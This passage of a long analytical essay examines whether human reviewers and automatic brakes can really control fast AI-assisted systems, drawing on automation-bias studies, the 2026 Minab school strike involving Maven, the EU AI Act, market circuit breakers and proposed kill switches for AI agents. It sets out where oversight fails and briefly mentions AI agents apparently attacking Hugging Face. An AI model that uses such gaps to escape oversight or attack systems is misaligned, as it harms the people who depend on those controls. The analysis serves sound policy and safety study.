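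Writers often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The introduction to the Rodriguez interview states that reporting the attack would almost certainly have led to retaliation. Scharre's earlier account is more cautious, because nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done. They might have noticed the same oddity or waited for confirmation from radar. But relations between the two countries were very tense, and some Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise would be cover for an attack.

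A single success also doesn't show how often human judgement works. Altmann and Sauer mention other false alarms on both sides during the Cold War, including one caused by a training tape mistakenly loaded into a warning system, and in each case people checked and held back. But people know of these alarms only because they did not end in a nuclear war. People were also in the loop in cases that ended badly, including the Patriot operator who approved the shot at the Tornado and the crew of the Vincennes.

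Petrov's judgement would have looked very different if the missiles had been real, because his report of a false alarm would have left Soviet leaders with even less time. Waiting is most useful when a false alarm is more likely than an attack, acting on a false alarm would be disastrous, and a country can still respond after the delay. All three conditions probably held in 1983, but a ship's crew with a missile 50 seconds away cannot wait and still respond.

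## Whether a human reviewer still decides

Petrov could overrule the warning system because he had a few minutes to think and knowledge of nuclear strategy that the computer lacked. A reviewer without time or knowledge of their own may still be formally in the loop, but can approve everything a system proposes without deciding anything.

A reviewer decides only if they would respond differently to a wrong recommendation than to a right one. The approval rate alone does not show this. If 99 percent of recommendations are right, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 percent of them, which is almost the same rate as a reviewer who approves everything.

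### Forty-eight seconds

Suppose a system sends an officer 600 recommended targets during an eight-hour shift. Without breaks, the officer has 48 seconds for each. An independent check might mean finding a recent satellite photo, comparing it with an older one and searching public sources for the address. If this takes 15 minutes, checking all 600 would take 150 hours, or almost 19 officers working a full shift. One officer could check 32 and would have no time to look at the other 568.

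A conscientious officer might compromise by checking 25 targets properly and giving the others ten seconds each. If 2 percent of the recommendations are wrong, there are 12 bad ones in the shift. If the officer chose the 25 at random, they would properly check one bad recommendation every two shifts, on average. Choosing suspicious cases would work better, but only if the errors are visible in a ten-second look.

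Extra time is of little use to a reviewer who has nothing to check the recommendation against. If four fifths of the mistakes come from outdated entries in a database, an officer who can see only that database will catch at most one mistake in five, even with all day for each target. A second reviewer with the same screen cannot raise that limit. Homeland Security Newswire's *Untying the Ooda Loop* describes software that merges the first two stages of Boyd's cycle, observing and orienting, and gives commanders a finished picture of the battlefield. This saves time, but it also removes the raw information a commander might have used to reach a different view.

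Reviewers may also have good personal reasons to approve a target they doubt. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a recommendation is wrong. The officer loses 1 point with superiors for delaying a sound target and 20 for approving a bad one, but only a quarter of bad approvals are discovered. The expected loss is then 0.9 points for delaying and 0.5 for approving, so the officer approves, although the people at the target have far more to lose. A commander worried about a faster rival will presumably increase the penalty for delay.

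### What experiments have found

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested both in 1999 with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Students with an automated aid noticed 59 percent of the events that the instruments showed but the aid failed to report, while students without an aid noticed 97 percent of the same events.

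People do not all trust machines equally, however. In an experiment that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short training course could make reviewers trust AI more without making them better at the job. The participants were members of the public, though, and no lives depended on their answers.

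Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in a 2024 review of how people and AI perform together. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by 0.23. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, which is what a reviewer does. Working together produced a gain when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

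This finding implies that human reviewers will reduce accuracy more as software improves. But average accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose a system makes ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions, one of them disastrous. A reviewer who prevents that mistake and adds 15 trivial ones lowers average accuracy but may still be worth having. The review contains little about whether human reviewers actually catch disastrous mistakes, and its experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before the current generation of models.

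In a more recent trial, reported in a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, against 84.9 percent for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 7 to 21. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The sample is small and newer models make fewer mistakes, but that also gives people less reason to stay alert for them.

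Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop judgement by exercising it repeatedly, so habitual deference to software will erode it. Their argument is mainly theoretical, but a 2025 study of 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres offers some evidence for it. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before their centres introduced an AI aid and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed at the same time.

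### Targeting in the war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data so staff can plan strikes in a single program.

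Anthropic's Claude is one component of Maven. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Maven running Claude helped generate and prioritise targets. The New York Times (2026) reports more specifically that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Defense One (2026) objects to descriptions of a "Claude-based system" and treats the model as one part of Maven.

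The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Stanley (2026), told a House subcommittee in May in *Written Statement for the Record* that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. He said the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and he also said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. These may be different steps, but he defines neither, and he does not say how much of the time saved came from human checks. Stanley was also asking Congress to support the programme.

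US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, according to officials cited in a Bloomberg investigation that Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* summarises. That is about one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer for each target because many people worked in parallel and planners had chosen many of the targets long before. Checking 1,000 targets independently for 15 minutes each would have taken 250 hours, or about 31 people working one eight-hour shift. A military able to run such a campaign could provide that many reviewers, so the pace alone did not make independent checks impossible.

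*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports former military officials' description of the usual approval steps. Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, keeps a list of fixed targets that it has built up over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look over the targets again and can request a closer comparison of satellite images if they see an anomaly. The officials did not know whether anyone requested such a comparison for the school in Minab.

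### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which also draws on the Bloomberg investigation. Some earlier reports put the death toll as high as 175.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By about 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An intelligence analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory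 intelligence.

If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, like that of the students who stopped watching their instruments. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. Palantir's statements can be true even if the officials are right, because users may have relied on the program for a check it was never supposed to make.

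| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US forces hit the school | Preliminary military inquiry, reported by The New York Times | Reported finding |
| Outdated intelligence led to the strike | Officials cited by several news organisations | Broad agreement, but the official report is unpublished |
| Staff relied too heavily on AI | Unnamed officials cited by Bloomberg | Reported finding of an unpublished inquiry |
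| People, not AI, were to blame | Former officials and others cited by Albergotti in March | Opinion, given early in the inquiry |
| The strike was a war crime | UN-backed fact-finding mission | "Reasonable grounds", not a court judgment |

The third and fourth claims conflict less than they seem to. Albergotti's sources blame the people who built the target list for overlooking both changes in the images and publicly available information about the school. Bloomberg's sources add that later reviewers trusted the software to find such mistakes. Albergotti notes that an internet search could have revealed the school. That search would have fit into the 48 seconds of the example.

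TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* reports that different agencies normally verify a target in several stages. In this case the reviewers seem to have relied on the same outdated record from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Zee News, no one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which map where civilians live and work, reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut those teams, which might have supplied the independent information that the other reviewers lacked.

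The status of these claims could change when the Pentagon publishes its report. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says senior officials intend to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, though the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way. Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress contain provisions to force its release. On the war-crimes claim, Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* says the UN mission's report is not binding but could contribute to later cases in international courts.

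At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This was apparently the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The hearing's five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon or Palantir. Their testimony is informed argument about the risk, but it does not establish what happened at Minab. The same is true of a letter, described by Briseño (2026) in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, in which Democratic lawmakers expressed concern that the Pentagon put adopting AI ahead of governing it.

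### What the rules require

The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires designers to make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive also requires training and realistic testing, and senior officials must review some kinds of autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It does not require a person to approve each shot or set a minimum time for a decision.

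The directive is also a policy the department wrote for itself. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, told the Senate and House armed services committees that federal law does not clearly prohibit AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control. The directive applies to weapons, whereas Maven is planning software whose recommendations go to people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House subcommittee wants controls to cover systems that influence decisions about force, including systems used to develop targets.

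Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

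These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. They do not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so they would not have covered Maven. They also may not cover many AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones.

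An employer could give the officer with 600 cases a course on automation bias, a clear explanation of the software and a button to reject any recommendation. The officer would then have nearly everything Article 14 lists, but only 48 seconds for each case. A court might well decide that such oversight is not effective, but the Act does not settle that in advance.

### Oversight as a shield

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded in 2022 that most call for oversight people cannot reliably provide. In his view, such policies make matters worse because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who signs off on its decisions. He wants agencies to show that the algorithm is suitable for the job and that the proposed oversight works, and to put that case to public review before they use the system.

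The evidence on automation bias supports the first part of Green's argument. The second part is harder to establish because it depends on what agencies would have done without the rule. Some would have dropped the system, but others would have used it without a reviewer.

An agency can test whether oversight works by planting errors. Airport security does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags. If an officer catches none of 30 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably below 10 percent. The result applies only to errors like the planted ones, but it is far more informative than an approval rate.

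In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described the human operators of automated systems as a "moral crumple zone". They absorb the blame and protect the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

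Vasquez was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had assigned her alone to watch a machine that rarely needed intervention, a job people are known to do badly. A firm that expects its reviewer to take the blame also has less reason to change the design or pay for enough reviewers.

### Deciding in advance

Summers accepts that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight while targeting at machine speed, and he wants them to redesign it. The closest precedent he gives is automated air defence, which completes an engagement without human intervention, but only within narrow limits people set beforehand. On this view people still decide, but they do so earlier, with days to think, and the machine carries out their decision.

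A limit can replace a reviewer completely where the dangerous condition is easy to state. For the Minab strike, targeting officials reportedly relied on satellite images about seven years old. Software could check in a fraction of a second whether a target has an image from the past year, and hold back any target that doesn't. By this account, such a rule would have stopped the strike until someone looked again. It would also delay strikes on some sound targets. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person cited by Bloomberg.

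People can also choose which actions need their approval. If only 30 of the officer's 600 targets lie near civilians, one person can spend 15 minutes checking each of those 30 and finish in seven and a half hours. But somebody has to sort the targets first. A program that sorted them using the targeting database would have put the Minab school among the routine military sites. The sorting has to use information from outside the system under review, such as public maps.

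The third method is to review a random sample of recommendations. If 2 percent of recommendations are wrong, a sample of 32 has about a 48 percent chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance. Checking 150 takes about five people one shift. A sample can reveal that the system has a fault, but it doesn't catch errors in the cases outside it. That is acceptable when people can reverse those decisions, as with spam filtering. For strikes, the sample is useful only if no strike in the batch goes ahead until the reviewers have finished.

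The three methods do not work for some judgements. Summers explains that in British practice a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike might split a coalition or anger a country whose help is needed for a settlement. No fixed rule can determine whether a strike is wise, and the answer can change within a day. Someone who approves a category of targets in advance has not considered the consequences of striking a particular one days later.

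In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The system's behaviour has to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and at least one person involved in its design or use has to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a commander who sets a narrow limit may meet both, even if asleep when the system acts. The officer with 600 cases fails both if approvals do not depend on whether a target is sound.

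Advance limits count as control when the people who set them understood the situations the system would meet, and when the system cannot exceed them. Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed the second test because nobody had connected it to anything that could block an order. Conditions also change, so somebody has to see the results soon enough to revise the limits before serious harm occurs.

Rivalry makes the first requirement much harder to meet, because the situation includes another side's secret software. Both swarms in a flash war could obey their limits, each firing only when fired upon. Each commander would have controlled their own side's shots in the sense of having approved the rule behind them, but neither would have decided to fight the battle. A limit on how many times a swarm may return fire before it must withdraw would stop its side of the exchange, whatever the rival's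 software did.

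## Automatic brakes and agreements between rivals

A swarm that stops returning fire after a set number of shots restrains only its own side, but a stock exchange can stop all its traders at once. Exchanges do this with circuit breakers, rules that people write in advance and that automatically pause trading when prices cross a set limit. Nobody has to notice the problem, understand it or decide anything before the pause begins, and people do those things during the pause.

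### Price bands and market-wide halts

American exchanges set up their first circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6 percent in one day in October 1987. They did not halt trading in the flash crash of 2010. A halt then required the Dow to fall 10 percent, and it fell about 9 percent, according to *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review that exchanges and trading firms prepared for the SEC. The 10 percent halt also did not apply after 2:30 p.m., and the fund company started its program at 2:32. The five-second pause in Chicago came from a separate rule at the futures exchange.

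After the crash, regulators added a brake for individual shares, described in the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. A computer tracks each share's average price over the past five minutes and sets a price band around it. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) gives the usual width as 5 percent either way for large companies and 10 percent for most others. Shares cannot trade outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for at least five minutes.

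A large company's share that has averaged $40 can therefore trade only between $38 and $42. Nobody could sell it for a penny, as happened with some shares in 2010, and a price swing lasting a few milliseconds would stop at the edge of the band without pausing trading. An earlier version of the rule paused trading only after a sale at an extreme price, so one mistaken trade could trigger a pause.

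Every second, computers compare the S&P 500 index with its previous close. A fall of 7 percent stops all share trading for 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13 percent. Each halt can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A fall of 20 percent closes the market until the next day.

The length of a trading pause limits what people can do during it. In five minutes, a firm's staff can check whether a price is real, look for news about the company and switch off a faulty program. In fifteen minutes, they can cancel orders, consult a manager and decide whether to buy at the lower price. Central banks and governments usually need longer, so only the 20 percent halt gives them time to act before trading resumes.

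### The halts of March 2020

The 7 percent circuit breaker first halted the market on 9 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, and did so again on 12, 16 and 18 March. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, and the one on 16 March came after one second. Exchanges halted trading in more than 9,000 securities on time, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

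The futures exchange in Chicago did not receive the automatic signal. Its staff waited on a conference call for the New York exchange to announce the halt, then stopped trading by hand about a minute after the market crossed the limit. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays. That did little harm in 2020, but in 2010 the E-mini futures contract fell 1.7 percent in 15 seconds.

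The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had apparently calmed the market without doing harm. Its members were judging their own rules, and their evidence is less clear than their conclusion. They concluded that second-by-second price swings in ordinary shares settled to the level of a calm January, but their charts show the swings settling to about the level of other turbulent days that spring. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* is also favourable, but it comes from the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association.

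*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. Just after each restart, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. A pause should encourage this buying, since a crash ends when buyers return.

None of these studies tests a brake on machines that are reacting to one another. Prices fell in March 2020 because a pandemic was shutting down economies, and the futures had reached their overnight limit before three of the four halts. A 15-minute pause cannot change news like that. A pause should work better when programs are reacting to each other's sales, but the main evidence for this is the five-second pause in Chicago.

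### Pauses that made things worse

On 24 August 2015, after a wave of selling that began in China, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 327 exchange-traded products, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Gerig and Murphy found that about one in five such funds paused at least once. In their sample, most of the first pauses came in the opening 15 minutes, although the price bands that trigger a pause were twice their usual width then.

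Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its basket. That morning, traders struggled to tell what the baskets were worth. The New York exchange opened many shares late because its staff were opening them by hand. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that the largest S&P 500 fund had already fallen more than 5 percent before trading officially began. A trader who cannot price the basket, or sell it, takes a large risk by buying the fund, however cheap it looks. In a speech reported by Markets Media, the SEC's chair similarly warned that a fund's price can move far from its implied value when market makers step away.

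The price bands then slowed the recovery. If a fund opens in a panic at $70 while its holdings are worth $93, and each reopening price can be at most 10 percent above the last, the price can rise only to $77, then $84.70, then about $93, with a five-minute pause before each step. Even if buyers know the right price from the start, reaching it takes 15 minutes. On one exchange, limits on the reopening price also left many orders unfilled.

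The funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved least closely with it. Gerig and Murphy suggest that investors were selling these funds to get out of the whole market quickly. A fund's size and usual trading volume made no consistent difference to how likely it was to pause.

Much of the trouble came from how trading restarted after a pause, which exchanges could fix. In 2016 the SEC changed how the price band is set for a security that does not trade in the opening auction, to avoid unnecessary pauses. Some exchanges also began extending a reopening auction if the price would otherwise fall outside the auction's limits. In March 2020, funds on the exchanges with this rule were less likely to pause again soon after reopening.

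China's automatic brake failed because traders could anticipate it. From the start of January 2016, a 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of Chinese shares, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. The index crossed both limits on 4 January, the first trading day, and Shanghai closed at 13:33, according to *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) from HKEX, the company that runs Hong Kong's exchange. On 7 January, according to HKEX's notices, trading in Shanghai halted at 09:42, restarted at 09:57 and closed for the day at 09:58, which gave investors about 13 minutes to trade. The regulator suspended the brake that evening, after four trading days.

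If the market is down 5 percent and another 2-point fall will close it, an investor who wants to sell that day has good reason to sell at once, but doing so brings the closure nearer. Economists call this the magnet effect. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that the threat of a halt forced investors to speed up their trades. It also cites the end of a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders as a reason for the fall. The regulator's spokesman said that the brake was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good (Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016)).

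American exchanges had made nearly the same mistake in October 1997. Their circuit breaker halted trading after a fall of 4.5 percent, then closed the market for the day less than an hour later, when the fall reached 7.2 percent. The two thresholds were 2.7 percentage points apart, compared with 2 in China and 13 between the first halt and closure under current American rules.

The MWCB Working Group found that March 2020 showed no magnet effect, which is a rush to sell before a halt. The index fell further after each of that month's four halts, but never as far as the 13 percent limit. Four days are not much evidence, and nobody has seen how traders behave near the 20 percent limit, which would end trading for the day. Programs would win a race to sell before a limit, and AI agents that know where the limit is may learn to sell just before the market reaches it.

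### Taking away the prize for speed

A circuit breaker does not affect a speed race until something goes wrong. Cramton and colleagues, who measured the race between Chicago and New York, proposed ending it by having exchanges match orders in batches instead of one at a time. An exchange would collect all orders that arrive within a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then hold an auction that sets one price for everyone.

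Arriving early within an interval earns nothing in such an auction. A faster trader benefits only when news comes so close to the deadline that their message gets in and a slower rival's does not. If the speed advantage is *δ* and the interval is *τ*, the probability of this is

*δ / τ*

In London, the winner of a race between traders beat the nearest loser by a median of 46 microseconds. If the market held an auction every tenth of a second, that lead would matter only about once in 2,200 races. Even then, several fast traders would usually make the deadline, and the auction would favour whoever offered the best price.

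IEX, a stock exchange that the SEC approved in 2016, instead delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by passing them through 38 miles of coiled cable. The delay works because IEX can update certain orders to match prices on other exchanges without sending the update through the coil. By the time a fast trader's message arrives to exploit an old price, those orders have already been repriced. An equal delay for everyone would not end the race by itself, since the first message into the coil would also be the first one out.

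An exchange could also delay traders who accept offers but not those who post them. This would protect every posted price but would let a market maker withdraw an offer while an investor was trying to accept it. In 2020 the SEC rejected a delay of this kind at another exchange because, in the SEC's view, the exchange had not shown that the rule was free of unfair discrimination.

Auctions and delays this short would not bring people back into the decision, because a tenth of a second is less than half the average human reaction time. Auctions every ten minutes would give people time to think, but traders might move to an exchange that doesn't make them wait. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections, so each has little reason to change on its own. In March 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading.

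Longer intervals might work better outside finance. Tomašev and colleagues expect people's AI assistants to negotiate with each other at high frequency. If a hotel opened all its bids for a room once an hour, the assistants would gain little from bidding faster. Few customers would mind the wait, and each could read their assistant's offer before it became final.

### Brakes for AI agents

British financial regulators are now asking what would stop a market full of AI agents. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that keeping a person in the loop for everything an agent does "is unlikely to be realistic". She was talking about payments and shopping as well as trading, and thought more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be necessary.

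Breeden said the simulations that the Bank is running with the BIS and the Bundesbank could explore whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She did not propose introducing a kill switch. Another possibility is to build public aims, such as stability, into the agents' objectives.

A circuit breaker stops everyone for a fixed time, while a kill switch could stop only the AI agents and leave other traders active. To use a kill switch, the exchange would have to know which orders came from agents, and an owner might enter an agent's order by hand. The agents might also include many of the buyers, so removing them all at once could deepen a fall in prices, as the trading firms' own pauses did in 2010.

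The warning that a kill switch could stop vital functions comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for a meeting on 9 February. The consortium includes people from banks, technology companies and universities, and some questioned whether switching off a faulty system might also impede payments across the financial system. Members also discussed how agents could make decisions so quickly that they would challenge existing safeguards, including kill switches and circuit breakers. These are the members' views, not Bank policy, and the meeting's rules kept the speakers anonymous.

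It is hard to satisfy both concerns. A switch that has to act within a second must be automatic, and an automatic switch will sometimes be wrong. If it checks the payment system once a second and gives a false alarm only once in 100 million checks, it will stop payments by mistake about once every three years.

At their next meeting, members distinguished between problems that spread within minutes, such as after a shared supplier fails, and errors that build up gradually across many firms. A circuit breaker might catch the first kind but would miss the second, which someone may be able to see only by comparing several firms. According to the Bank of England's minutes, a member also suggested that agents able to drive customers' behaviour on a large scale would need stronger controls, including kill switches. A bank whose customers' assistants all moved their savings elsewhere on the same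 morning would have a problem even if no agent had malfunctioned.

The members also discussed separating a model's reasoning from the software that carries out its actions. For example, a language model might decide to pay a supplier £1 million, but an ordinary program with a fixed limit of £10,000 would block the payment. This control stops one payment and lets the rest continue, so it avoids the main danger of a kill switch. But it would not stop 1,000 agents from each sending £9,000 to the same wrong account.

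To provide some protection in advance, Tomašev and colleagues would have agents trade in a partly separate market, perhaps with its own currency, so that a crash there would be less likely to spread. An operator could then halt the agents' market without stopping wages or food deliveries. The researchers accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, and they say no participant alone controls the degree of separation. A firm that connected its agents directly to real customers would presumably win business from firms that kept theirs apart, and the same competitive pressure leads firms to remove human checks.

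### What a brake needs

Markets can use circuit breakers because somebody has authority over every trader, a computer can measure the trigger, and investors can safely wait while trading is stopped. Other contests between fast systems lack one or more of these conditions:

| Setting | Authority over all parties | Measurable trigger | Safe stopped state |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share trading | Yes | Yes, the fall in an index | Usually, for 15 minutes |
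| AI agents making payments | Partly, through the banks they use | Uncertain, since a wrong payment can look normal | Only if essential payments continue |
| Cyber conflict | No | Rarely, since intruders hide | Only for systems people can do without |
| Clash between automated forces | No | Partly, but the two sides have different data | Only if both sides stop |

Several organisations can share the authority. In March 2020, competing stock exchanges stopped together because they followed the same rule and received the same signal. For AI agents, the authority would probably have to cover the companies that supply the models. British regulators could gain such powers over important technology suppliers to banks, but in April 2026 the chair of parliament's Treasury Committee complained that these powers were "sitting unused" (Insurance Journal). A minister said the government expected to choose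 the first companies to be covered that year.

In cyber conflict, nobody can order both attacker and defender to stop. An AI developer comes closest, because it can shut down every agent that runs on its own servers, but it cannot shut down models that others have downloaded and run themselves. It also has to know that a shutdown is needed, and OpenAI did not recognise its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended. Defenders can still disconnect their own machines, which is safe for an online shop overnight but may not be for a hospital.

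Two armies have no common operator either, and if only one stops firing, it may lose its weapons. The danger is smaller if the other side's software only responds to attacks. In the earlier example of two 100-drone forces, each side's software launched two drones for every one the other side launched. If the side that fired first by mistake is limited to two volleys, it launches one drone and then four, while its opponent launches two and then eight. The exchange ends after 15 launches instead of 185. But an enemy attacking on purpose would not stop there, and a commander who cannot tell a mistake from an attack will be reluctant to accept the limit unless the other side has one too.

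### Promises between governments

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments put this in their public accounts of the meeting, not in a treaty, and did not define human control. Software could arguably produce the warning, draw up the options and recommend a response without breaching the affirmation, as long as a leader had six minutes to accept the recommendation.

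Neither country is likely to let the other examine its nuclear command software. Even an inspector who saw it could not rule out a different version the next day. Spies and satellites may reveal that crews still train to launch missiles, but not whether a launch requires the crews' consent. The promise to keep a human check may hold anyway, because a country whose submarines can survive an attack gains almost nothing by automating the decision. If each side prefers to keep the check as long as the other does, as in the stag hunt, even an unverified statement may help.

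In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel is far too slow to stop two swarms from destroying each other in seconds, but it could be valuable in the hours afterward, while leaders decide whether to retaliate.

A message is weaker evidence of a malfunction if a deliberate attacker would send it too. Suppose leaders think an attack was equally likely to be intentional or a malfunction. If every government would call to explain a malfunction, but half of deliberate attackers would also call as a cover, the call raises the probability of a malfunction to only 67 percent. Suppose the caller also withdraws its other drones. If every government would do both after a malfunction, but only one deliberate attacker in 20 would, the probability rises to 95 percent. The two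 governments would therefore benefit from agreeing in advance on what each will do after an incident, as well as whom to call.

Either government can make a routine call to check that the channel works, but it cannot check in advance whether the other will answer in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

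The wider talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, and the group reports to a review conference in November 2026. The conference decides by consensus, so any major military power can block a rule it opposes. Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons could refuse to sign it.

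A ban on weapons that attack without human approval would also be difficult to verify. A drone that waits for approval can look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including the human order behind it, and give inspectors a short code computed from the record. An altered record would no longer match the code, so inspectors investigating an incident could detect the change. They could not tell whether the army had recorded every attack, or whether the person who approved an attack had really checked it.

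Rivals can check distances much more easily than software. An agreement to keep drone swarms 30 kilometres apart would give each side about 17 minutes' warning. Radar would show a breach, and neither side would have to reveal its code. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement in 1972 that required their warships to keep clear of each other and barred them from aiming weapons in mock attacks. Crews could see whether the other side complied. Distance gives less protection against faster weapons (a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in 100 seconds) and none against an attack on a computer network.

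## From a fast accident to lasting loss of control

When a safeguard fails, people can usually build a better one afterwards. American exchanges did so after the crash of 2010, and China's regulator withdrew its badly designed circuit breaker after four trading days. After a crash, an outage or a short clash between drones ends, people still own the machines and write the laws. Anyone who argues that machine-speed competition could exclude people permanently has to explain why people would not regain control.

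Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they note that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at another. In 2010 traders lost control of prices for a few minutes, but regulators kept control of the rules. A loss of control lasts only if it reaches the level at which people repair failures at lower levels. In this view, AI can make people lose control, even at that level, by disrupting what they are trying to do, even if no AI system gains control in their place.

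### Four ways a loss could last

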